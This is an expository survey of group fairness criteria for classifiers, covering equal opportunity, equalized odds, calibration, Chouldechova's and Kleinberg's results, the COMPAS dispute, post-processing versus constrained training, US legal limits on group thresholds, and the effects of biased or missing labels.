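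A calibrated score with one threshold for everybody can still produce unequal precision. Suppose an employer accepts everyone who scores above 0.5. In the first group, 40 people score 0.9 and 10 score 0.6, while in the second, 10 score 0.9 and 40 score 0.6. The employer accepts 50 people from each group, of whom 42 are qualified in the first (84% precision) and 33 in the second (66%). Precision differs only because more people in the first group score well above the threshold.

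A difference in precision is therefore poor evidence of a double standard. Pandya discusses a 2025 proposal by Gaebler and Goel to get better evidence by combining precision with the selection rate. If a group has a lower selection rate but higher precision, the decision maker must be holding it to a higher standard. For example, if the employer had accepted only 20 people from group b, 19 of them qualified, group b would have a selection rate of 20% and a precision of 95%, against 56% and 86% in group a. This would suggest discrimination against group b. In the original example, both of group b's figures are lower, so the test is inconclusive. The test assumes that the ratio between the two groups' distributions of success probability always rises or always falls as that probability increases.

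### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova used an equation between four rates to show why equal precision conflicts with equal error rates. In a group of N people with base rate p, the classifier makes TPR × pN true positives and FPR × (1 − p)N false positives. Precision fixes the ratio of false to true positives among the people accepted, which is (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

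FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

She writes 1 − FNR (one minus the false negative rate) where this version has TPR. The right-hand side is 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group a and 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.8 = 0.2 in group b.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, then by the equation their false positive rates must differ, which equal opportunity allows. Suppose the number of unqualified people accepted from group b falls from 14 to 4. Precision in group b is now 24/28, or 86%, the same as in group a, and the true positive rates are still both 80%. The table compares this version of group b with the earlier ones.

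| | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Group b, equalized odds | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Group b, careless selection | 15 of 30 | 41 of 70 | 56% | 50% | 59% | 27% |
| Group b, equal opportunity and demographic parity | 24 of 30 | 32 of 70 | 56% | 80% | 46% | 43% |
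| Group b, equal opportunity and equal precision | 24 of 30 | 4 of 70 | 28% | 80% | 6% | 86% |

In the last row, the selection rates are in the same two-to-one ratio as the base rates, as Thorndike's rule required. The employer would fall far short of the four-fifths rule. It would also need a score that separates qualified from unqualified people much better in group b than in group a, because raising group b's threshold would usually exclude some of the 24 qualified people along with the 10 unqualified ones.

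Equalized odds, by contrast, generally conflicts with equal precision when base rates differ. If TPR, FPR and precision are all equal across groups, p/(1 − p) must be equal too, and so must the base rates. Chouldechova states this without exceptions, but it fails if the classifier never accepts an unqualified person, because precision is then 100% and FPR is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. An employer that hired 48 of the 60 qualified people in group a, 24 of the 30 in group b and nobody else would satisfy both equalized odds and equal precision, even though it refused 18 qualified people. Few real classifiers avoid false positives entirely, so this exception rarely applies.

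### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 in an argument over COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica published the error rates given in the previous section and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, showed that COMPAS was well calibrated.

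Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal precision at every "high risk" cutoff of 4 or above, but its error rates differed at every cutoff. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so by her identity, a score with equal precision could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

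In this dispute, Y = 1 means reoffending, and a high-risk rating corresponds to acceptance. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), are 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. If the tool had equal precision and caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Combining these base rates with ProPublica's error rates gives a precision of about 62% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is consistent with Northpointe's defence.

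But the base rates don't dictate how large the imbalance must be in each kind of error. Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 60% and a false positive rate of 23% for both groups. By the identity, it would then catch 33% of black reoffenders and 54% of white ones. Innocent defendants would face the same risk of a wrong rating whatever their race, and the imbalance would lie entirely among the people who did go on to reoffend. Equal opportunity, with "did not reoffend" as the favourable outcome, would hold. So equal precision did not force COMPAS to make more mistakes about harmless black defendants than about harmless white ones, although avoiding this might have required a different score. (The figures also take recorded reoffending at face value.)

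### What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups, in the strict sense that a score of v means a probability of v in each group
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people with Y = 0

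They proved that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates. This applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment. They also proved that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

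A short calculation shows why the theorem holds. Let m₁ be the average score of the people in a group with Y = 1, and m₀ the average score of those with Y = 0. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, and therefore

m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁).

If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, then either p/(1 − p) is also the same, so the base rates are equal, or 1 − m₁ is zero. If 1 − m₁ is zero, everyone with Y = 1 scores 1 and everyone with Y = 0 scores 0, so prediction is perfect.

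Decisions based on calibrated scores can satisfy equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are far from perfect, as the two-group example shows. In group a, suppose the 56 accepted people each have a score of 86%, the share of them who are qualified, and the 44 refused people each have a score of 27%, since 12 of them are qualified. In group b, the scores are 63% and 10%. These scores are calibrated within each group. An employer who accepts everyone above 50% will make exactly the decisions in the table, with true positive rates of 80% and false positive rates of 20% in both groups.

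The theorem still holds, because it concerns average scores. Scores for qualified people average 74% in group a and 52% in group b, and scores for unqualified people average 39% and 20%, so both balance conditions fail. The decisions have unequal precision, as Chouldechova's identity requires, but calibration doesn't require equal precision. A developer may therefore be able to have both calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates, though sometimes only by using a different threshold for each group.

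### Calibration with a single error constraint

Equal opportunity is only half of equalized odds, because it requires balance in the positive class alone. Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that calibration is compatible with one equal-error constraint of this kind but in general not with two. They measured errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. If qualified people average 0.8 in both groups of the example, unqualified people must average 0.30 in group a and 0.09 in group b, according to the equation for m₀.

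Even the compromise has a drawback, because it can mean discarding useful information about one group. Suppose the best available calibrated scores give qualified people an average of 0.8 in group a and 0.7 in group b. If the developer can't improve the scores for group b, equalising the averages means lowering the one for group a. The method that Pleiss and colleagues analysed does this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of group a with the group's base rate, 0.6. Doing this for half the group lowers the average for its qualified members to 0.7. The scores remain calibrated because 60% of a random selection from group a are qualified.

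The randomisation also raises the average score of unqualified people in group a from 0.30 to 0.45, while group b's stays at 0.13, so balance for the negative class gets worse. Randomisation can't always equalise the averages for qualified people, because a calibrated score never gives them an average below their group's base rate. If the average in group b were 0.5, no calibrated score for group a could match it. Pleiss and colleagues proved that when the compromise is possible, no algorithm does better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. A qualified applicant in group a may then lose a job because the employer deliberately ignored what it knew about her, and nobody in group b gets a more accurate score.

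## Making a classifier satisfy it, and what that costs

Hardt and colleagues equalize true positive rates without retraining the model. They use a derived predictor, which computes a new decision from only the model's original decision or score and the applicant's group, sometimes with some randomness. A developer needs past outcomes for each group to fit the derived predictor, but not to apply it.

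### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

Before the change in the two-group example, group a is at (20%, 80%) on the ROC plot and group b is at (20%, 60%), where the first number is the false positive rate and the second is the true positive rate.

If the developer knows only an applicant's group and the original decision, there are just two numbers to choose in each group: p₁, the chance of accepting someone the classifier accepted, and p₀, the chance of accepting someone it refused. The new rates are

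new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR).

As p₁ and p₀ vary between 0 and 1, the new point covers a parallelogram. For group a, the corners are (0, 0) for refusing everyone, (20%, 80%) for keeping every decision, (80%, 20%) for reversing every decision and (100%, 100%) for accepting everyone. The developer can reach any point inside the parallelogram and none outside it.

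Equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height. Equalized odds requires them to coincide, so the shared point must lie where the parallelograms overlap. The developer wants the permitted choice with the lowest expected loss. This loss is a weighted sum of the four probabilities, and the constraints are also linear, so standard software can solve the problem almost instantly as a linear program. The example's eight counts of accepted and refused people supply all the coefficients.

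If every mistake costs the same, the solutions are:

| | Group a: TPR, FPR | Group b: TPR, FPR | Mistakes in 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80%, 20% | 60%, 20% | 46 |
| Equal opportunity | 60%, 15% | 60%, 20% | 56 |
| Equalized odds | 60%, 20% | 60%, 20% | 58 |

To satisfy equal opportunity, the employer rejects a random quarter of the people the classifier accepted in group a. To satisfy equalized odds, it keeps about 73% of those acceptances and also accepts about 7% of the people the classifier rejected in that group. Neither correction benefits anyone in group b. Closing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off is called levelling down.

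If refusing a qualified person were twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one, the least harmful way to reach equal opportunity would instead leave decisions for group a unchanged. In group b, the employer would accept everyone the classifier had accepted, plus a random half of the people it had refused, for a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 60%. That helps qualified people in group b, but it's a crude way to find them because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show which refused applicants came close.

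### Choosing thresholds for a score

With a score, each group has a whole ROC curve instead of one point. To satisfy equal opportunity, the developer chooses one true positive rate and sets each group's threshold where its curve reaches that rate. If the curves are continuous, every rate from 0% to 100% is available in every group, so one fixed threshold per group is enough, without randomizing any decisions.

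The remaining choice is the height of the line, which is the true positive rate the groups will share. The lowest achievable loss is a convex function of this rate, so it falls to a minimum and then rises. A search can find the minimum by comparing the loss at two heights, discarding the part of the range from the height with the higher loss to the end nearer it, and repeating.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because the groups must have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate, and their ROC curves may have no useful point in common. Suppose the scores of unqualified people have mean 0 in both groups, while those of qualified people have mean 2 in group a and 1 in group b, all normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Thresholds of 1.16 in group a and 0.16 in group b give both groups a true positive rate of 80%. The false positive rates are then 12%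 in group a and 44% in group b, where the score is less informative, and no threshold in group b gives both 80% and 12%.

The developer can only bring group a down to group b's level. One way is to accept 40% of group a by lottery and apply a strict threshold of 1.57 to the rest. Qualified people in group a still have an 80% chance of acceptance, but unqualified people's chance rises from 12% to 44%. In general, the lottery mixes two thresholds. People who score above both are accepted, people who score below both are rejected, and those in between are accepted at random. The best ROC curve available under equalized odds is the lowest of the groups' curves at each false positive rate.

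A fixed threshold in each group can still equalize both rates if the two groups' curves cross at a useful point. If the curves coincide, this works at any point on them. In the earlier example of identical curves with scores shifted by 2, thresholds of 1 and −1 give both groups a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%.

### When correcting afterwards is as good as anything

Hardt and colleagues proved (Proposition 5.2) that training a model without regard to fairness and repairing it later isn't wasteful if the model's score is perfect. Let R\* be the true probability that an applicant will repay, given her features and her group A. However mistakes are weighted, and for any oblivious criterion, including equal opportunity, at least one predictor derived from R\* and A is as good as every other predictor that meets the criterion.

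The proof starts with any classifier that meets the criterion and replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person from the same group with the same R\*. Both people are equally likely to repay, so the swap doesn't change the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. The new procedure therefore has the same expected loss and still meets the criterion, but it uses only the applicant's R\* and group.

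Real scores only approximate R\*. To measure how far off a score is, consider the people with one particular group and outcome, and compare the share above some threshold under the real score with the share under R\*. Let d be the largest such difference over all groups, outcomes and thresholds. Their Theorem 5.6 bounds the price of the approximation:

expected cost of the corrected predictor ≤ expected cost of the best fair predictor + 2√2 × d.

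If the loss from a mistake is at most 1 and d is 0.01, the corrected predictor's expected loss per decision is at most 0.028 higher than that of the best fair predictor. If d is 0.1, the bound is 0.28, which is weak, since tossing a coin has an expected loss of at most 0.5. Nobody knows R\* in practice, so a developer can't compute d exactly. The bound also doesn't limit the loss from requiring fairness, because it doesn't compare the corrected predictor with the original model. Hardt and colleagues recommend the correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

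### The cost to a lender

They estimated that cost for an imaginary lender, using 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850, and the people fall into four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. People counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The lender profits from applicants whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%, so it loses about 4.6 times as much (82/18) on a bad loan as it would earn on a good one. That threshold corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans.

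| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, wherever profit is highest | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, accepting the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, accepting the same share of each group | 69.8% |

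Under the two most profitable rules, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost 19.8%, because the scores predicted default best for white applicants and the lender had to give up that advantage. Under equal opportunity, it could use the more accurate scores to refuse more of the white applicants who would default. Under equalized odds, it had to treat every group's defaulters alike and so classify everyone as poorly as the group with the least informative scores. It responded by lending more cautiously, which made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race. (Whether it's right to put such costs on the lender is a question for a later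 section.)

The percentages are illustrative. Default on any account is much more common than default on a new loan, which was about 2% at the same cutoff. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure partly because it makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see. A lender with a different break-even point would also get different percentages.

### When the model has discarded what the correction needs

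Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, found cases in which correction after training fails badly. In a version of their main example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership A matches repayment Y in 95% of cases, and a feature X, such as a clean payment history, matches Y in 90%. X and A are independent given Y.

The most accurate classifier ignores X. It accepts everyone with A = 1, refuses everyone with A = 0 and is wrong 5% of the time. Its true positive rates are 100% for A = 1 and 0% for A = 0. The correction can use only the group and the original decision, which here are identical, so it can equalize the rates only by giving everyone the same chance of acceptance, and it is then wrong half the time. A classifier that used X alone would also satisfy equalized odds, but would be wrong only 10% of the time.

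This doesn't contradict Proposition 5.2, which requires the true probabilities rather than the decisions based on them. Here the probabilities of repayment are:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 99.4% | 68% |
| A = 0 | 32% | 0.6% |

With thresholds of 80% for A = 1 and 20% for A = 0, the lender accepts exactly the people with X = 1, as the accurate fair classifier does. So a developer who expects to correct a model should keep its scores.

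Keeping the scores doesn't always help. If the model may use only one feature, or if the developer limits the total size of its weights to prevent overfitting, even the best score of the permitted kind can depend on A alone. Correction then yields a constant again. Developers nearly always restrict their models somehow, because nobody can learn arbitrary true probabilities from a finite sample. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers have to account for fairness during training. They propose training a classifier under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then using the other half to correct the remaining gap. They also prove that the training step is computationally intractable in general, and offer a weaker condition that makes it feasible for linear models.

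### Group membership and the law

Group-specific thresholds can also be illegal in the United States.

In 1991, Congress made it unlawful under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores for" them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). An employer that corrected a screening test in the way described above would violate the statute, even if it meant to give qualified people an equal chance.

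The main rule for lending is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. Lenders often don't have this information anyway. They generally may not ask for it except for purposes such as monitoring compliance, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Of the five rules in the credit-score study, only the race-blind one looks safe for an American lender, because the other four, including the profit-maximising rule, use race.

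One exception was the special purpose credit program, which a lender could set up for an economically disadvantaged class of people. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule barring lenders from defining these programs by race, colour, national origin or sex (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), effective July 21, 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center judges that the rule practically ends the programs for for-profit lenders (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). Lenders therefore have fewer lawful ways to close a gap, and they have less legal reason to look for one because the rule also removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework,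 Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

Some researchers have designed methods around these limits. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses one threshold for everybody, though it acknowledges that group-specific thresholds can give better combinations of fairness and accuracy. *CAFP* (2026) averages a model's predictions over the possible group memberships, so the applicant's actual group doesn't directly affect the result. In Woodworth's example, averaging the probabilities in the table with equal weights gives 66% to everyone with X = 1 and 34% to everyone with X = 0, and a single threshold of 50% then gives the accurate fair classifier. But averaging doesn't remove the information other features carry about group, and *CAFP* guarantees only a bound on the remaining gap in error rates. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts the linear program to data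 that records each person's group only in a deliberately scrambled form.

### Constraints during training

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* presents a method that enforces the constraint during training and doesn't need the protected attribute at decision time. The method works with any learning algorithm that accepts a separate penalty for each possible mistake on each training example.

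The exponentiated gradient method resembles a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner trains a classifier to minimise its error plus penalties for violating the fairness constraints. The auditor measures the gaps in true positive rates between groups and increases the penalty for the most violated constraint, and the learner then retrains with the new penalties. The method is named after the rule the auditor uses to update the penalties.

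In the two-group example, the penalty for wrongly refusing a qualified person starts at 1 in both groups. The classifier accepts too few qualified people in group b, so the auditor might raise the penalty there to 1.4 and lower it in group a to 0.8. The increase is twice the decrease because group a has twice as many qualified people, and the weighted changes must cancel out. After enough rounds, the developer keeps all the classifiers and draws one at random for each decision. With few groups, the developer can instead try a grid of penalties and keep a single classifier, though it may be less accurate or leave a modest gap in true positive rates.

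In theory, the random mixture is as accurate as any classifier of the chosen type that meets the constraint, apart from small errors from limited data and rounds. That avoids Woodworth's objection, but only if the learning algorithm can find the classifier with the lowest weighted error in each round, which is often hard. The 2018 version covers yes-or-no decisions. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to several classes.

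The 2018 experiments compared this constrained training method with Hardt's correction on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. The correction made the gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more mistakes than constrained training did at a similar gap. In the other cases, the two performed about equally well. Both had access to the protected attribute, so the experiments didn't measure how much worse constrained training performs without it.

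### Which approach works better in practice

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that many such comparisons were unfair to the correction. Researchers usually required the correction to close the gap completely but let other methods leave part of it open. They also compared methods built on different models, so a method could outperform the others because its underlying score was better, not because it handled fairness better.

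To remove the first problem, they wrote a linear program that corrects a score to within any chosen tolerance. Allowing a tolerance can also make randomisation unnecessary. In one of their examples, exact equalized odds required randomisation, but allowing a difference of 5 percentage points did not.

For the second problem they introduced "unprocessing". They take a model trained to be fair and choose the threshold for each group that maximises overall accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and model B is 78% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 79%, A is still more accurate, and after A is corrected so that its gap is also 5 points, it will probably be more accurate than B was originally.

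Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them large samples from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. In every case, the most accurate model, once corrected, matched or beat all the others at every level of the gap, within the margin of error. They measured equalized odds, so the result doesn't directly cover equal opportunity. They saw no sign of Woodworth's counterexamples in these data, perhaps because modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to the true probabilities.

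This is strong evidence, though one of the authors was defending his own method. It covers only tabular data, and results for images or text might differ. Fairness methods may still be useful in training, since on three of the five census datasets the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with one. The extra computation may explain this, because exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

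More recent results are mixed. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares Hardt's correction with a penalty during training on the Adult income data, with gender as the protected attribute. The equalized-odds gaps were nearly the same (2.1 points for the correction and 2.3 for the penalty), but accuracy was 80.3% with the correction and 83.3% with the penalty. Given Cruz and Hardt's work, some of that difference may come from the underlying models. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested methods on models trained with artificial records, generated to reveal little about any real person. Correcting the models' outputs gave the largest and most reliable reductions in group gaps, though the calibrated variant that Pleiss and colleagues analysed was the least predictable of the corrections.

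Woodworth and colleagues suggested training under a constraint and then correcting the outputs. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), this combination usually gave results between those of the two methods used separately. A more flexible correction, described in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), can hold several gaps to a chosen level at once, including the gap in true positive rates, although it sometimes has to relax that level slightly.

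Correction can also widen the difference in error rates in ordinary use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the version in Fairlearn, a popular software toolkit, to eight prediction tasks. On law school data, it cut the largest difference in error rates from 53 percentage points to 1 for one model. On agricultural loans, where the difference between types of business was only 7 points, the correction raised it to 18.

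Some of the failures came from choosing thresholds on the records used to train the model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. In a test on student grades, with demographic parity as the target, thresholds chosen this way widened the gap in selection rates from 24 to 36 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on records not used in training, the gap fell to 1 point.

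## What the metric cannot see: bad labels, hidden causes and subgroups

Every correction described so far treats the recorded target as the truth. Hardt and colleagues warn that this target may be unreliable or biased, and ask developers to examine it before relying on their criterion.

### When the records miss qualified people

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants to hire good employees. The company can't observe how good an employee is, so it trains its model on performance reviews, although studies have found that reviews understate the work of some groups. It then checks the model for fairness against the same reviews.

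Suppose the employer in the two-group example does this. Its reviewers identify 30 qualified people in group b but underrate 10 others who are also qualified. The classifier accepts 24 of the 30, so the measured true positive rate is 80%, as in group a. But because it has learned to imitate the reviews, it accepts only 2 of the 10 who were underrated.

| | Group a | Group b, as recorded | Group b, in fact |
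|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Qualified people accepted | 48 | 24 | 26 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Unqualified people | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The measured gap is zero, but the actual gap is −15 percentage points. The employer can't work this out from its own records, even if it learns that the reviewers missed exactly 10 people. The classifier might have accepted none of the 10 or all of them, so the actual true positive rate could be anything from 60% (24/40) to 85% (34/40).

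In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) proved limits of this kind for risk tools such as COMPAS. Developers train and test these tools on rearrest because nobody can observe reoffending directly. The limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in who gets arrested for violent crime, but it probably is for drug crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as black Americans, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

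They asked what would happen to ProPublica's findings if white defendants had really reoffended as often as black defendants. In that case 12% of the white defendants reoffended without being caught. With "did not reoffend" as the favourable outcome, the recorded true positive rates were 77% for white defendants and 55% for black defendants. With the base rates given earlier, the theorem puts the real figure for white defendants between 71% and 96%, so the gap of 22 points could really be as small as 16 or as large as 41. It is larger than 22 if COMPAS rated more than 23% of the uncaught reoffenders as higher risk. That seems likely, since it gave that rating to 52% of the white reoffenders whom the police did catch. (The calculation assumes that there were no false arrests and that the police caught every black reoffender, which Fogliato and colleagues call implausible but convenient.)

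A lender can also distort the target while keeping accurate records. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that sets interest rates with a separate model. If that model charges one group higher rates, more of that group will default, and the bank's records will then show a lower base rate of repayment, which the bank helped to cause.

### Label errors that do no harm

Equal opportunity can still be measured when reviewers overlook some qualified people, provided that being overlooked is unrelated to the classifier's decision among the qualified people in each group. Suppose the reviewers had overlooked 10 of the 40 qualified people in group b at random. The classifier accepts 65% of the 40, so it would accept about 65% of the 30 who remained on record, and the audit would still reveal the gap. The chance of being overlooked can differ between groups. The reviewers must also not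 have recorded any unqualified people as qualified.

These errors can still distort the false positive rate, because the overlooked people are recorded as unqualified. If reviewers overlooked 10 of a group's 50 qualified people, a perfect classifier accepts all 50 and appears to make 10 false positives. When the other group's records are accurate, the classifier appears to violate equalized odds but still satisfies equal opportunity.

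*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that an equal opportunity constraint, which usually reduces accuracy, can improve it when the training labels are biased. If reviewers overlook many qualified people in a disadvantaged group, even its strongest applicants may be labelled unqualified more often than not. An ordinary learning algorithm will then reject the whole group. Under the constraint, it could do so only by rejecting everyone in the other group too, which would make it far less accurate. Under certain conditions, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the biased records while meeting the constraint is also the most accurate one for the true outcomes.

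The conditions are strict. The best possible classifier must accept the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in both, which implies equal base rates. The disadvantaged group also must not be too large, and its outcomes must not be too unpredictable. If it is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, the result holds for any rate of random mislabelling below 100%. It also holds if qualified members of the group are missing from the data at random. Demographic parity fails in that case. If half of each group is qualified but half of the disadvantaged group's qualified members are missing, a perfect classifier accepts a third of that group in the data and half of the other.

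Blum and Stangl admit that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. The more serious problem for an auditor is that overlooked people are seldom a random sample. If a reviewer underrates people with career breaks, a classifier trained on the reviews will overlook many of the same people.

### Measuring against a faulty record

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tested the effect of bad labels by changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training examples to negative. Unfairness grew with the share relabelled, and the effect was considerably stronger than that of having too few examples from the group.

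Label errors in the data used to set the threshold may do more damage than errors in the training data. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a test of this with a model that classifies breast density in mammograms. In one set of runs, label errors in training made little difference when the threshold was set with clean labels. When those labels had errors too, true positive rates fell by nearly 10 percentage points in every subgroup. In the worst case, the errors affected a majority subgroup that the model could distinguish from the others, and that subgroup's true positive rate fell to 52%.

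A measured gap can even shrink while the real one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from segmentation, the task of outlining objects in images. Performance there is measured by the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas. As label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones. A developer who tuned the model to close the measured gap might have widened the real one.

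Labels produced by another model can also make small differences statistically significant. *False Confidence* (2026), a study of spine scans, ran 63 tests for disparities in the accuracy of a model's outlines. Scoring the outlines against experts' labels produced no significant results, while scoring them against labels from a related model produced 11. The measured gap was smaller with the related model's labels, but the two models' outlines matched so closely that most of the random variation disappeared.

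The obvious remedy for bad labels is to label at least some cases carefully. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a way to estimate the difference in true positive rates from a small labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one. Its simulations used 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled cases. The method reduces how many cases an auditor has to label, but those labels still have to be right.

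If better labels aren't available, the auditor can ask how much error it would take to overturn the result. Fawkes and colleagues wrote software that searches for the largest and smallest values of a fairness metric consistent with a given amount of error. For a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult income data, they found that the real gap could be the maximum possible if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing. This is a worst case, and a realistic assumption about where the errors fall would narrow the range. But all 14 benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of the problems they studied (a doubtful target, a selected sample, or an outcome influenced by the decision maker's other policies), and about 60% had all three. Demographic parity was the least sensitive metric, as expected, because it ignores the target.

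### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. This problem, called selective labels, also occurs in bail decisions, since a defendant can fail to appear in court only if the judge releases her.

A lender cannot measure the gap in true positive rates using only the loans it granted. Everyone in that data was accepted, so the true positive rate of its decisions is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap is therefore always zero.

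The lender in the first section accepted 400 people in the larger group and 200 in the smaller one who went on to repay. It refused 180 people in the larger group and 170 in the smaller one. If anywhere from none to all of the people it refused would have repaid, the true positive rate could be from 69% to 100% in the larger group and from 54% to 100% in the smaller. The smaller group's rate minus the larger group's could be anything from −46 to +31 points, so the lender doesn't know which group has the lower rate.

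Some lenders fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, so the measured gap depends on that model's errors. In the smaller group, 100 of the 170 refused applicants would have repaid, which makes the real true positive rate 200/300, or 67%. If the model predicts that only 50 would have repaid, the calculated rate is 200/250, or 80%, the same as in the larger group. The lender could therefore close its measured gap just by underestimating how many refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues derive conditions under which a small measured gap guarantees a small real one. To guarantee a real gap within 10 points, a lender must reduce the measured gap to 5 points or less and show that its prediction errors nearly balance across groups.

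### Unfairness that survives the correction

A lender might instead audit a new classifier on its past borrowers. The rates are then meaningful, but they describe only those people. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied what happens when a developer equalizes true positive rates on such data and then applies the classifier to everyone.

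Suppose groups a and b each have 100 creditworthy applicants, with the same spread of credit scores. In the past, the lender gave loans to all 100 in group a but required higher scores from group b.

| Credit score | Creditworthy applicants in each group | Past borrowers, group a | Past borrowers, group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 |

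To get a true positive rate of 80% in its records, the lender must accept high and medium scores in group a (80 of 100) but only high scores in group b (40 of 50). Applying these thresholds to all applicants reproduces the old prejudice, because the lender then accepts 80% of the creditworthy people in group a and 40% of those in group b. A single threshold would have produced no gap.

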